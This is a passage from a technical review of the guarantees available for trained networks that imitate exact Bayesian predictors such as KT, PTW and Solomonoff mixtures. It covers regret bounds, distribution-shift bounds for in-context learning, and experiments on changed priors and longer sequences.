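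With η = 0.01, the bound is 5.4 bits for C = 10, 32 bits for C = 1,000 and almost 16,000 bits for C = 1,000,000. Up to about C = 1,000, most of the bound comes from log₂ C, which reflects the change of prior and would remain after perfect training. For larger C, the network's own error dominates.

Grouping tasks together can make a guarantee much tighter, as the PTW prior shows. About 23 per cent of sequences from this prior contain six or more switches, according to a formula that Genewein and colleagues derived in 2023. Each arrangement of that many switches has a weight of at most 2⁻¹³, so the single-task bound for any one of them is 150 bits or more. For the whole group, C is only 4.4, so a network with a gap of 0.01 bits is, on average over the group, within 3.5 bits of the best predictor for the group.

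### Giving rare tasks more weight in training

The same theorem gives developers a reason to train more on important but rare tasks. Suppose a family of tasks makes up one millionth of the training data. The bound allows the network's average regret over the family to exceed the best predictor's by almost 16,000 bits. If the developer sets aside 1 per cent of training for the family, C falls to 100 and the bound falls to 12 bits. The other tasks keep 99 per cent of their weight, and their average regret can rise above the original mixture's by at most 0.04 bits.

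This trade-off looks very favorable only if the gap stays at 0.01 bits on the new training mix. Added tasks use up some of a small network's capacity, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much the gap would grow. The 12 bits are also an average over the family, so the predictor can still do badly on a rare member. The most important limitation is that the method helps only with tasks the developer foresaw.

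Li and Teng apply the calculation to fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a finished network on new tasks. Developers often mix in some of the original data, called replay, to stop the network from forgetting what it learned. If replay makes up 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data, the extra regret on the original tasks is at most 5.4 bits, again with η = 0.01. Without replay, the original tasks have zero weight and the theorem gives no limit.

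### Networks that imitate Solomonoff's predictor

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to train on everything a computer can generate. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explored this in *Learning Universal Predictors* by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Because the programs' length and running time are limited, the training distribution only approximates Solomonoff's mixture, but it approaches the mixture as the limits rise.

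In the ideal case, the single-task bound applies to every computable source, and a source whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. Solomonoff's limit therefore becomes K + η · 2ᴷ, up to a constant factor. For a source with a 100-bit program and a gap η of 0.01 bits, the added term η · 2ᴷ is about 10²⁸ bits.

Li and Teng prove that this exponential term is also unavoidable for infinitely many sources. They look for strings that are as rare under the mixture as the sources that print them. Each candidate is m ones, a zero and then m arbitrary bits. There are 2ᵐ such strings, so at least one needs a program of m bits or more. The number of leading ones determines where each string ends, so no candidate is the beginning of another. A standard theorem on codes then limits the mixture's probability for each string to about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is now the length of the string's shortest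 program. A source that prints the string followed by endless zeros is hardly more complex than the string, so a predictor can fail on that source with very little effect on η.

A more basic difficulty is that a trained network's gap to Solomonoff's mixture must be infinite if the sequences have no maximum length. A finite gap would make the total squared error finite on every computable sequence. But *Solomonoff induction* also proves that any computable predictor fails on the sequence that always takes the bit it considers less likely. The squared error there is at least ½ at every step. Generating this sequence doesn't need unusual computing power, since *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that the opposing predictor takes only about as long to run as the original. A finite gap is possible only up to a fixed length, such as 256 symbols, and the guarantee ends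 there.

The choice of programming language also matters more for a nearly optimal predictor than for the exact mixture. If programs in one language are at most c bits longer than in another, switching languages changes a source's weight by a factor of at most 4ᶜ. Li and Teng point out that the guarantee keeps its form, with extra terms of order c and 4ᶜ · η. An overhead of 10 bits would be trivial for the exact mixture, but for a network with a gap η of 0.01 bits, the factor is 2²⁰ and the extra term is again over 10,000 bits.

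These results weaken the case for relying on program-generated data alone, but they support mixing it with real data. The real tasks then have a guarantee that depends on their share of the training mix, regardless of their complexity. Li and Teng draw the same conclusion and cite the proposal by Grau-Moya and colleagues.

### Learning from a finite sample

So far η has been the gap on the whole training distribution, but a developer has only a finite number, m, of training sequences. Li and Teng separate two sources of error that more data would not remove. Representation error is the smallest gap that any setting of the weights can reach, and optimisation error is how far the trained model's loss on the training data is above the lowest possible. They prove that the probability of the gap exceeding the sum of these two errors by any fixed margin falls exponentially as m grows.

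With enough data, every possible sequence appears about as often as its probability predicts, so the training loss is close to the true loss for every predictor. The proof needs a great deal of data because its bound on the failure probability falls exponentially at a rate that depends on the square of the rarest sequence's probability. If all binary sequences of 256 symbols are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the bound stays above 1 until the number of training sequences exceeds 10¹⁵⁶. Feder and Urbanke's transformer came within 0.002 bits of the mixture after 1.28 million sequences, so the theorem does not explain why training works so well in practice.

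Even when a large gap is very unlikely, the expected gap can be infinite. Li and Teng show this with a single toss of a fair coin. The learner must choose between a predictor that gives tails a probability of 1 and one that gives it ¾. If all m training tosses are tails, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵐ (about one in a million for 20 tosses), the learner picks the predictor that is certain of tails. That predictor has an infinite log loss if the coin then lands heads. Any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite.

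Squared error avoids the problem because it cannot exceed 2 per symbol. Li and Teng therefore redefine the gap as the total squared difference between the forecasts of ξ and ρ. The expected gap is at most the sum of the representation error, the optimisation error and a term that shrinks exponentially with m. Their other theorems still hold with slightly different constants. Apart from rounding, a standard transformer never gives a symbol zero probability, so its log loss would be very large instead of infinite.

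### How far this answers the lack of guarantees

In 2023, Genewein and colleagues could offer no formal guarantee for networks that imitate algorithms such as the KT estimator and PTW. The new theorems supply one for tasks inside the training prior, and the argument behind them extends a little further. It needs only the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every sequence x of the tested length, and a classical regret bound is an inequality of exactly this kind. If an algorithm's regret against μ never exceeds B bits, its probability for each sequence is at least 2⁻ᴮ times μ's. A network with a gap of η to that algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at most

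1.58 · (B + 2ᴮ · η) bits.

For the KT estimator over 256 tosses, B is 5. A network that imitates it with a gap of 0.01 bits therefore has an expected regret of at most 8.4 bits on any coin, even though the training prior gives each coin zero weight. The table also applies the formula to PTW's bounds, with the same η = 0.01 and 256 symbols.

| Source | Algorithm's bound (bits) | Bound for a network that imitates it (bits) |
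|---|---|---|
| Any fixed coin (KT estimator) | 5 | 8.4 |
| No switch (PTW) | 6 | 10.5 |
| Switch after symbol 128 (PTW) | 12 | 84 |
| Switch after symbol 64 (PTW) | 17.5 | 2,960 |
| Switch after symbol 100 (PTW) | 34.5 | 380 million |

Each extra bit in the algorithm's bound, B, doubles the second term of the network's bound, so a strong guarantee weakens only slightly but a moderately weak one becomes useless. For a fair coin and the mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, B is 82.4 bits. Even with the gap of 0.0017 bits that Feder and Urbanke measured, the network's bound is more than 10²² bits, whereas the network would lose about 71 bits if it followed the mixture.

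The KT estimator's 5-bit guarantee also holds for every sequence, even one an adversary picks, while the network's 8.4 bits are only an average over the tosses of a coin. The KT estimator gives any particular sequence with equal numbers of heads and tails a probability of about 2⁻²⁶⁰, so a network could give one such sequence a far smaller probability without noticeably changing η. An adversary who found that sequence could cause an enormous loss.

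To turn the theorems into numbers, a developer must know both w and η. This is easy for coins, but for a language model w is unknown, and η can't be measured because nobody can compute the exact mixture. There is some evidence that the gap between model and mixture is not negligible. In tests described in a May 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues, Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate a condition that every Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data does not matter. Genewein and colleagues also identify practical bounds for imperfectly trained networks as an important direction for research. Li and Teng have supplied the general form of such bounds and sketched two changes to the training objective that would make them less sensitive to w, but w and η are still unknown for language models.

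The bounds also hold only up to the sequence length for which η was measured. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. The theorems give no guarantee for those tests, even on the tasks that appeared most often in training.

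## Bounds proved for trained transformers under distribution shift

Li and Teng's bound treats a network as a black box, using only the gap η and the weight that the training prior gives to the test tasks. It sets no limit when that weight is zero. Other researchers have proved bounds for particular kinds of transformer, using the network's smoothness or its learned parameters. Some of these bounds cover inputs and tasks that never occur in training.

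Most of this work concerns regression. A task is now a function f, such as a straight line with a particular slope. The prompt lists example inputs x with their outputs y, often with added noise, and ends with a query, a new input whose output the network must predict. The usual loss is squared error. The distribution of functions and the distribution of inputs can shift separately.

### The Wasserstein distance

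The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1 in training, and equally likely to be 0 or 3 in testing, the distance is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs (L is its Lipschitz constant), its averages under two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. Two of the bounds below apply this fact to a network's error.

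### A penalty for changed inputs

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) studies a simplified transformer with uniform attention. One subnetwork turns each example into a list of m features. The model averages these lists with equal weights, and a second subnetwork predicts from the average and the query.

The expected squared error is the sum of two parts. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one, so it corresponds to η. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about f that remains given the examples, which no network can remove.

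On data like the training data, they prove that the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/D) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, D is the number of input coordinates plus one, and α (at most 1) measures the smoothness of the Bayesian predictor. With five input coordinates, α = 1 and the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink as (pN)^(−1/4). Halving them takes 16 times as much data.

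Their theorem on distribution shift allows the inputs to change but keeps the same functions and noise. For α = 1, it gives

change in Bayes gap ≤ 2(B_M + B_f)(L + Λ)(2 + L_f) · W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the training and test inputs. B_M and B_f are the largest absolute values of the network's predictions and of the functions. L, Λ and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the Bayesian predictor, the network and the functions. The proof has four steps:

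1. If the prompt changes by one unit of distance, the difference between the network and the Bayesian predictor changes by at most L + Λ.
2. That difference is never larger than B_M + B_f, so squaring it multiplies the rate of change by at most 2(B_M + B_f).
3. The average squared difference therefore changes by at most this rate times the distance between training and test prompts.
4. Moving an input also moves its output, by at most L_f times as far. Counting the examples and the query, the distance between prompts is at most (2 + L_f) · W.

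Even if all five constants equal 1, the bound is 24W. The Bayes gap is then at most 4, so the theorem gives no information once W reaches 1/6.

The theorem also leaves out the posterior variance, the part of the error that even a perfect predictor would have. This variance can rise when the inputs change. For instance, if every example input is 0, the outputs give no information about the slope of a line through the origin.

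For a given network of this kind, a developer can set B_M by clipping the outputs and compute an upper bound on Λ from the weights. L, L_f and B_f depend on the tasks, and are known only when the tasks have a simple mathematical description. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest limiting the size of the weights to reduce Λ, but a network that is too smooth cannot follow a Bayesian predictor that changes quickly. They also trained a standard GPT-2 architecture. After about three examples, its error came close to that of a predictor given the type of function. The test prompts came from the training distribution, so the experiment did not test the penalty for changed inputs.

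### A penalty for changed tasks

Liu, Xie and colleagues proved a similar bound for changes in the tasks (*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, July 2026). Their model has ordinary softmax attention and any number of layers, but it omits the position labels that mark the order of a transformer's examples. They measure the shift with a "lifted" Wasserstein distance, in which the distance between two tasks is the Wasserstein distance between the data they produce.

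For any such network, the expected loss on the test tasks differs from the loss on the training tasks by at most

L_ℓ · (Λ + √2 · max(1, Λ)) · W,

where L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and W is now the lifted distance. Λ is again the network's Lipschitz constant, for changes in the examples or the query. A second theorem compares the trained network with the best network of its kind for the new tasks. The limit there is twice the expression above, plus terms that shrink with more training tasks, more examples per task and longer test prompts. With 20 input coordinates and one output, the term for test prompts of k examples shrinks as k^(−1/21), so halving it takes about two million times as many examples. Liu and colleagues prove faster rates for data that lie near a surface of lower dimension.

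The coins from earlier sections show that the lifted distance can be the same for two shifts with very different losses. Moving from a coin of bias 0.2 or 0.8 to a fair one shifts a probability of 0.3 from one face to the other, so the distance between the two-coin prior and a fair coin is 0.3. The bound is therefore finite, although the fair coin has zero weight in training. If the test uses only the 0.2 coin, half of the prior must move by 0.6, which also gives a distance of 0.3. However, the exact mixture loses at most 1 bit to the true source on the 0.2 coin, but about 71 bits on 256 fair tosses.

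The constant Λ is also too large for the bound to be useful here. After 256 tosses, changing one tail to a head moves the fraction of heads by 1/256 but can move the mixture's forecast from 0.50 to 0.76. Any network that matches the mixture therefore has a Λ of at least 68. The bound on the extra squared error is then at least 98, although squared error on a coin cannot exceed 1. The actual error rises from about 0.16 to 0.33.

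For deeper networks, the proof builds Λ layer by layer. If the attention and feedforward parts of each layer both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the limit grows about sixfold per layer and exceeds two billion after 12 layers. A real network may be much smoother on the prompts it receives, but the theorem requires a constant that holds for all prompts.

### The exact error of one attention layer

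*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact error instead of an upper bound, for a much simpler model with a single softmax attention layer. The functions are linear and noiseless. Each input is one of K orthonormal feature vectors, and each prompt contains every feature equally often. The network can therefore answer a query by finding the examples with the same input and copying their output.

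Its prediction is an average of the outputs, weighted by attention. If the correct feature gets a share a of the attention and each other feature n gets a share aₙ, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)² + Σ aₙ²,

in units where the correct answers have a variance of 1.

The researchers then replace the features with a new set, also at right angles to one another, and keep the same distribution of functions. Their theorem gives each attention share in terms of the angles between the old and new features. The table applies this theorem to the values in their simulation (four features and a total training loss of 0.01), assuming every new feature is tilted by the same angle out of the space that the old ones span.

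| Tilt | Attention on the correct feature | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 88% | 0.02 |
| 30° | 77% | 0.07 |
| 60° | 42% | 0.45 |
| 90° | 25% | 0.75 |

At 90°, the network spreads its attention evenly over the four features, so the correct one gets only 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The same can happen when the new features stay within the old space, if the query points in the direction of the average training feature, because the learned weights ignore that direction. The distance between the two spaces is therefore not enough to predict the error.

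Deng and colleagues also analyze continued training on the new features. The attention score for the correct original feature never falls, but scores for wrong features can rise if the change reverses some features and not others. In a simulation with two features, one of which stayed the same, performance on the original features got worse when the other was almost reversed but improved when it changed less.

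These formulas do not apply to larger models, where the researchers could only look for similar patterns. They trained BERT, an older language model, on fiction to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its error rose with distance from the training text for three other genres, but not for travel writing. On a more distant dataset, the error fell, rose and fell again as the distance grew.

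### Correcting a shift through attention temperature

The attention temperature τ divides the attention scores before the softmax, so a higher value spreads attention more evenly over the examples. A developer can change it without retraining the network. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) derives an exact error formula that includes τ.

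Their model has one attention layer, no feedforward part and an approximate softmax that is easier to analyse. The functions are linear, and the inputs, coefficients and noise all follow normal distributions. The result holds in the limit as the number of examples and the number of input coordinates both grow. The expected squared error then has the form

P/τ² − Q/τ + R,

where P, Q and R depend on the network's weights and on the means and covariances of the test data. If P and Q are positive, the best temperature is 2P/Q.

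Suppose the network was trained on inputs with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the test inputs have a variance of a. When there are many more examples than coordinates, the avoidable part of the error simplifies to

V · (a/τ − 1)²,

where V is the variance of the correct answers before noise. The network has learned to divide by the training variance, so its estimates of the coefficients come out a times too large. At the training temperature of 1, doubling the variance gives an avoidable error of V, which is as bad as always answering 0. Tripling it gives 4V. Setting τ to a removes the error completely.

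A single temperature cannot fully correct every change. If the variance doubles in only half of the directions, the avoidable error at τ = 1 is 67 per cent of V. The best temperature, 1.8, reduces this to 7 per cent. Other changes matter less in this model. A shift in the average input has no effect, because the approximate softmax subtracts the average. Changes in the noise or in the distribution of coefficients matter mainly when the prompt is short.

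The formula closely matched simulations with 50 input coordinates. It does not apply directly to a language model, so Demir and Doğan derived a rule of thumb from it. The rule sets the temperature in proportion to the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean. They tested it on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using science questions whose prompts included wrong example answers. Adjusting the temperature improved accuracy, but the theorem doesn't bound the remaining errors.

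### What must be known in advance

| Result | What may change | What the user must know | Can the constants be computed for a real network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakayama and Suzuki | Inputs | Distance between the input distributions; smoothness of the tasks and the Bayesian predictor | Only the network's part, from its weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Tasks | Distance between the task distributions | In principle, but the proved values are huge for deep networks |
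| Deng and colleagues | Input features | Every new feature vector | Only for the one-layer model |
| Demir and Doğan | Inputs, coefficients and noise | Means and covariances of the test data | Only for the simplified model |

A different measure of shift leads to different requirements. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, use the chi-squared divergence, which depends on how much more often tasks occur in testing than in training. For a single task of weight w and functions with values between −1 and 1, their limit on the expected squared error is

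4√(δ/w) + twice the exact Bayesian predictor's error on the task,

where δ is the network's average excess error in training. To keep the first term below 0.1, δ must be less than w/1,600. Like Li and Teng's bound, this one works well for tasks that are common in training and becomes infinite for a task of weight zero. It does not require a smooth network. The Wasserstein bounds do, but they can cover a new task that resembles the old ones.

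Both kinds of bound require information about the test data. A developer could estimate the Wasserstein distance from a large sample of test inputs, but the estimate converges slowly when the inputs have many coordinates. Demir and Doğan's formula requires less information. When prompts are long and variance is equal in every direction, a developer could estimate *a* from the inputs in the prompt, without their outputs.

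Before any test data exist, the developer has to assume either a limit on the size of the shift or a type of test distribution. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) bounds the loss on every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the training data. The developer has to choose r, and the bound does not cover larger shifts. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) instead covers a transformer trained on normally distributed inputs and tested on any log-concave distribution, a family that includes normal and uniform distributions. Its guarantee holds with high probability for any fixed input, which is stronger than a bound on the average error.

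The classical bounds hold for every sequence, so they need no such assumption. However, they limit only regret, while the Wasserstein bounds limit the change in the loss. The Wasserstein bounds apply only to averages, so an adversary could choose a single prompt that causes a much larger error.

The two Wasserstein theorems also assume that all examples in a prompt come independently from one task, and their models ignore the order of the examples. Such a network makes the same forecast after 128 heads followed by 64 tails as after 64 tails followed by 128 heads. It therefore cannot reproduce the forecasts of PTW set up for 256 symbols, which would favour tails in the first case and heads in the second.

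## Trained networks compared with exact algorithms on changed and longer sequences

Most of the proved bounds become very loose or infinite outside the training prior, so they give little idea of how well a particular network will predict there. For a few kinds of data, a program can compute the best possible forecasts, so experiments can measure this directly by comparing the network's forecasts with them. Many of the results come from experiments with small networks between 2020 and 2024. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports most of these results but has changed the conclusions about sequences longer than those in training.

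### Four switching rules and five kinds of network

The most detailed tests date from 2023, when Genewein and colleagues trained networks on tosses of a coin whose bias changes at hidden moments. Each new bias came from the KT estimator's prior, so the experiments differed only in where the switches fell. The researchers used four rules to place them:

- The PTW prior splits the sequence in half with probability ½, then applies the same rule to each half.
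- The LIN prior allows a switch after any symbol. If the current segment has lasted j symbols, the probability of a switch is 1/(2j).
- Uniform segments have random lengths, with every length from 1 to 256 equally likely.
- Periodic segments always last 20 symbols.

These rules produce very different sequences. The figures below follow from the rules, for sequences of 256 symbols.

| Rule | Average number of switches | Chance of a switch after symbol 128 | Chance of a switch after symbol 101 |
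|---|---|---|---|
| PTW prior | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| LIN prior | 17 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Uniform segments | 1.7 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Periodic segments | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers compared five architectures. A plain recurrent network (RNN) processes one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in the memory. The Stack-RNN and Stack-LSTM add a separate store to these two designs. The fifth was a 16-layer transformer, which can access all earlier symbols at every step.

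The researchers trained each architecture 10 times from different random starting weights and tested the networks on 10,000 new sequences of 256 symbols. They scored each network by its total regret against a predictor given the current bias at every step. The comparison methods were PTW, LIN and a KT estimator that restarts at every true switch. A predictor would not normally have the switch locations, so this KT estimator shows the best achievable result.

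### Results on the training distribution

On data from the training prior, the best run of every architecture was close to optimal, except that the plain RNN had slightly higher regret on PTW data. Some runs trained less successfully, but on LIN data every run matched LIN almost exactly.

On periodic segments, the networks learned when the switches come and did as well as the KT estimator that restarts at each switch. That estimator has an average regret of about 25 bits over 256 symbols, compared with about 113 bits for a predictor that always gives a probability of one half.

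In 2026, Feder and Urbanke confirmed that small networks can match exact predictors this closely for sources with up to 64 symbols. The gap for their largest models was below 0.01 bits per symbol.

### Changed switch positions

Genewein and colleagues then took the networks trained on PTW data and tested them on uniform segments. These networks had slightly lower regret than PTW, and those that had matched PTW most closely in training seemed to be the least robust.

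The likely reason is PTW's prior, which gives a probability of 50 per cent to a switch in the exact middle and 0.4 per cent to one after symbol 101. With uniform segments, these two positions are about equally likely. A network that has learned this prior only roughly will spread some of the probability to other positions, which raises its regret on PTW data but lowers it on uniform segments.

By contrast, networks trained on LIN data had regret very close to LIN's on uniform segments, whatever the architecture. LIN's prior gives nearly the same probability to a switch after symbol 101 as after symbol 128, so the training data contain switches everywhere and have no sharp pattern that a network might learn imperfectly.

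Periodic segments are a harder test for networks trained on PTW or LIN data, because neither prior favours regular spacing. The exact algorithms' guarantees are also very weak here. PTW needs 31 segments to fit a switch every 20 symbols, which gives a bound of 136 bits, and LIN's bound for the same switches is about 143 bits. Both bounds are higher than the average regret of a predictor that always predicts a probability of one half. The actual regret can be much lower, but the proofs don't guarantee this.

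The researchers also ran the reverse test, giving data from the PTW and LIN priors to networks trained on uniform segments. The networks could not outperform the algorithms on average, since each algorithm is optimal on average for data from its own prior. These tests can only measure how much performance a network loses by training on the wrong switch positions.

### Lower average regret without a guarantee

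Networks trained on uniform segments had lower average regret than LIN on such segments. LIN has a guarantee that covers switches at any position, and the networks have no guarantee.

The difference comes from the prior. For a single switch after symbol 100, LIN's regret bound is about 25 bits. An exact mixture with the right prior for uniform segments would have a bound of about 18 bits, because it does not set aside probability for the many short segments that LIN's prior allows. The networks presumably learned something close to this mixture.

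Genewein and colleagues knew of no exact algorithm for uniform segments, so they could not measure how close the networks came to the optimum. However, LIN would become exact for these segments by changing only the probability of a switch after the current segment has lasted j symbols, from 1/(2j) to 1/(257 − j).

The comparison shows that a predictor without a guarantee can be better on average than one with a guarantee. But the networks' advantage is an average over 10,000 random sequences from their own training prior, while LIN's guarantee also covers untested sequences.

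### Later tests with changed sources

Some later experiments changed the source of the sequences. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes a transformer trained on two kinds of Markov chain, one where the next symbol depends on the last symbol and one where it depends on the last three. When tested on chains that depended on the last four symbols, the transformer did not learn the necessary statistics of five-symbol runs. An exact mixture over the training chains could not have learned them either, so this failure comes from the training prior and is not evidence of a fault in the network.

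In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) studied a control engineering problem in which a network receives noisy measurements from an unknown linear system and must predict the next one. They compared a GPT-2-style transformer with a selective state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent network whose best-known version is Mamba. Like an LSTM, this kind of network carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next.

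In training, each system stayed the same for 50 steps. In one test, a different system replaced it halfway through. The error of both networks rose sharply at the switch and then fell. The state-space model recovered faster and reached a lower error. A Kalman filter, the optimal predictor for a known linear system, kept using the first system's equations, and its error stayed high.

This is encouraging, but the Kalman filter was a weak baseline because it could not adapt. The exact mixture over unchanging systems would be a fairer one. Feder and Urbanke made this kind of comparison for Markov sources that change after 256 symbols, and their transformer's extra regret was 0.350 bits per symbol, compared with a predicted 0.345.

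### Sequences of up to 4,096 symbols

In the 2023 study, Genewein and colleagues also trained networks on PTW sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096, using 1,000 sequences and 10 training runs. All five architectures fell further behind PTW as the sequences grew. The LSTM and Stack-LSTM did best and the Stack-RNN worst. The researchers judged that performance remained reasonably good and saw no catastrophic breakdown in the recurrent networks.

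Part of the decline comes from a change in where switches are likely to occur, rather than from length itself, because the PTW prior depends on sequence length. The most likely switch point is after symbol 128 in a sequence of 256 symbols, but after symbol 256 in a sequence of 512, where the chance of a switch after symbol 128 is 25 per cent.

The networks' errors on 512-symbol sequences reflect the prior they were trained on. In one example with no switches, the LSTM predicted worst relative to PTW around symbols 128 and 384. It had learned to allow for a switch at 128, and apparently did the same 256 symbols later. Otherwise its forecasts stayed stable, although the sequence was twice as long as any in training.

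On 500 such sequences, PTW gave a higher probability to a switch around symbol 256 than the networks did, so it predicted better when a switch came. On sequences with no switches, all the networks except the transformer did better than PTW. We would expect this from networks that predict well but with the wrong prior. The transformer seems to have had a second problem. In an example without switches, its forecasts got worse from symbol 256 onward, where its training sequences had ended.

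A separate experiment helps to distinguish the effect of length from that of the changed prior. Networks trained on 32-symbol sequences did worse on both shorter and longer sequences than networks trained at each test length. On the shorter sequences, the changed prior must account for the error, since training had covered all of those positions. For example, a switch after symbol 8 has a probability of 50 per cent in a 16-symbol sequence but 25 per cent in a 32-symbol one. On the longer sequences, both effects may contribute.

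Clearing the predictor's memory every 256 symbols avoids unfamiliar lengths altogether, but the predictor must learn the current bias again after each restart. For the exact PTW algorithm on data from its own prior, restarts would add at most about 2.6 bits to the average regret over 512 symbols, and about 60 bits (only 0.015 bits per symbol) over 4,096. A network that loses much more than this beyond its training length would probably do better with restarts.

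### Longer sequences with an unchanged prior

In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues ran a length test on random binary Markov sources, in which the next bit can depend on up to 24 earlier bits. Context tree weighting is the exact mixture for these sources. Its prior is the same for every sequence length, so a longer sequence continues the kind of sequence seen in training.

Recurrent networks and transformers in three sizes were each trained three times on 256-bit sequences, and their regret was measured on 6,000 test sequences. At the training length, the largest transformer matched context tree weighting and the largest LSTM came close. At 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. The prior had not changed, so the transformers failed only because the sequences were longer.

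Grau-Moya and colleagues saw a similar pattern on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer was clearly the best model on sequences of 256 symbols, but transformers again failed to generalise to 1,024.

An earlier result suggested that LSTMs easily handle moderately longer sequences. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained LSTMs on 20-step episodes and showed examples that ran for 30 steps. In a task with three possible outcomes, the forecasts remained almost identical to the exact Bayesian ones. In a task with two slot machines, the network's cumulative regret stayed essentially equal to that of the optimal strategy. These were three illustrative episodes per task, so they do not establish the average error or rule out occasional failures.

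### How transformers represent position

A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, including those after symbol 256, but its memory may still drift into states that never occurred in training. A transformer usually needs additional information about the order of the symbols, and in sequences longer than those used in training, this information can be unlike anything the network was trained on.

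*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) analyses networks that learn a separate set of numbers for each position. If no training sequence is longer than 256 symbols, the numbers for position 257 never affect the training loss, so the network's accuracy there can fall to chance. The transformers of Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used a fixed formula of sines and cosines, which gives a value for every position. The 2026 paper notes that performance declines more gradually with such a formula.

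Developers can address the first problem by labelling the symbols of each short training sequence with random, increasing positions from a much larger range. The network then learns to use high position numbers without processing long sequences. Earlier work found that this restores length generalisation.

Another option is to encode only the distance between two symbols. Genewein and colleagues used such a relative encoding, but their transformer still had trouble after symbol 256. Distances of more than 255 symbols were also new to it. They had chosen this encoding from three candidates because it gave the lowest regret at the training length. One of the rejected candidates, ALiBi, was designed for test sequences longer than those in training. Choosing by regret at the training length may therefore have ruled out an encoding that would have done better on longer sequences.

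Leaving out explicit position information does not solve the problem either. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) studies language models trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One model received no explicit positions, but the researchers could still read a token's position from the model's internal values. Their measure of how well this worked rose by 7.2 percentage points between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, while the model got worse at retrieving information from long texts. In a similar model with explicit positions, the measure rose by only 0.6 points.

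The researchers attribute the decline to positional overfitting, in which the model learns to rely on position signals that are reliable only within the training length. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. If it is right, more training can improve a model at familiar lengths while harming it at longer ones. Similarly, the 2023 networks that fit PTW best performed worst when the switch positions changed.

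### State-space models and newer transformers

The advantage of recurrent networks on longer sequences has also appeared in newer architectures. Tang and colleagues trained a transformer and a state-space model on 10,000 linear systems for 30 steps each, then tested them on 10,000 new systems for 50 steps. The two networks had similar errors up to step 30. After that, the transformer's error clearly rose, while the state-space model's stayed comparatively stable. The transformer had 3.3 million trainable parameters, five times as many as the state-space model.

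Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report a more favourable result for transformers in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. Their data came from hidden Markov models, sources with a hidden state that changes at random and affects which symbols appear. Each source had five possible states and five symbols. Each sequence began with an encoded description of its source, so the network had to track the hidden state but did not have to learn the source's probabilities from the data.

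The transformer was trained on 20 steps. The table gives the average difference between the entropy of a model's predictions (their uncertainty in bits) and the exact entropy, for the full transformer and for a version trained without attention in its top two layers.

| Network | 20 steps (training length) | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
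| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |

The full transformer's error remained small at 50 steps. A network of the same size with neither attention nor memory had an error of about 0.4 bits at every length. Agarwal and colleagues found no sudden jump in the transformer's error after step 20 and take this as strong evidence that the transformer had learned a general method for updating its predictions.

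The error still rises steeply after step 20. The averages in the table include the first 20 steps, where the error should be the same as before. If so, the error over steps 21 to 30 averages about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times the error within the training length. It is surprising that the errors are this small, because the network used trained absolute positions, which should fail beyond the training length according to the 2026 analysis.

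Entropy is also an incomplete measure of accuracy. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 for heads have the same entropy, so a forecast can have the right entropy and still be badly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compared the full probabilities with the exact ones at 20 steps and found close agreement, but they report only the entropy error for the longer sequences.

The second row of the table matters more to anyone who relies on a small training error. At 20 steps, the two networks differed by only about 0.0015 bits, and both would have looked nearly exact. At 50 steps, one had an error of 0.03 bits and the other 1.79 bits. For comparison, the maximum entropy for five outcomes is 2.32 bits.

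The same study is evidence against LSTMs being the safer choice in general. In a comparison of architectures on the hidden Markov task, Mamba had an average error of 0.024 bits at the training length, a transformer 0.049 and an LSTM 0.411. The LSTM did no better than the network without attention or memory. A transformer of about the same size had an error of only 0.000075 bits in the main experiment, so the results seem to depend heavily on the setup.

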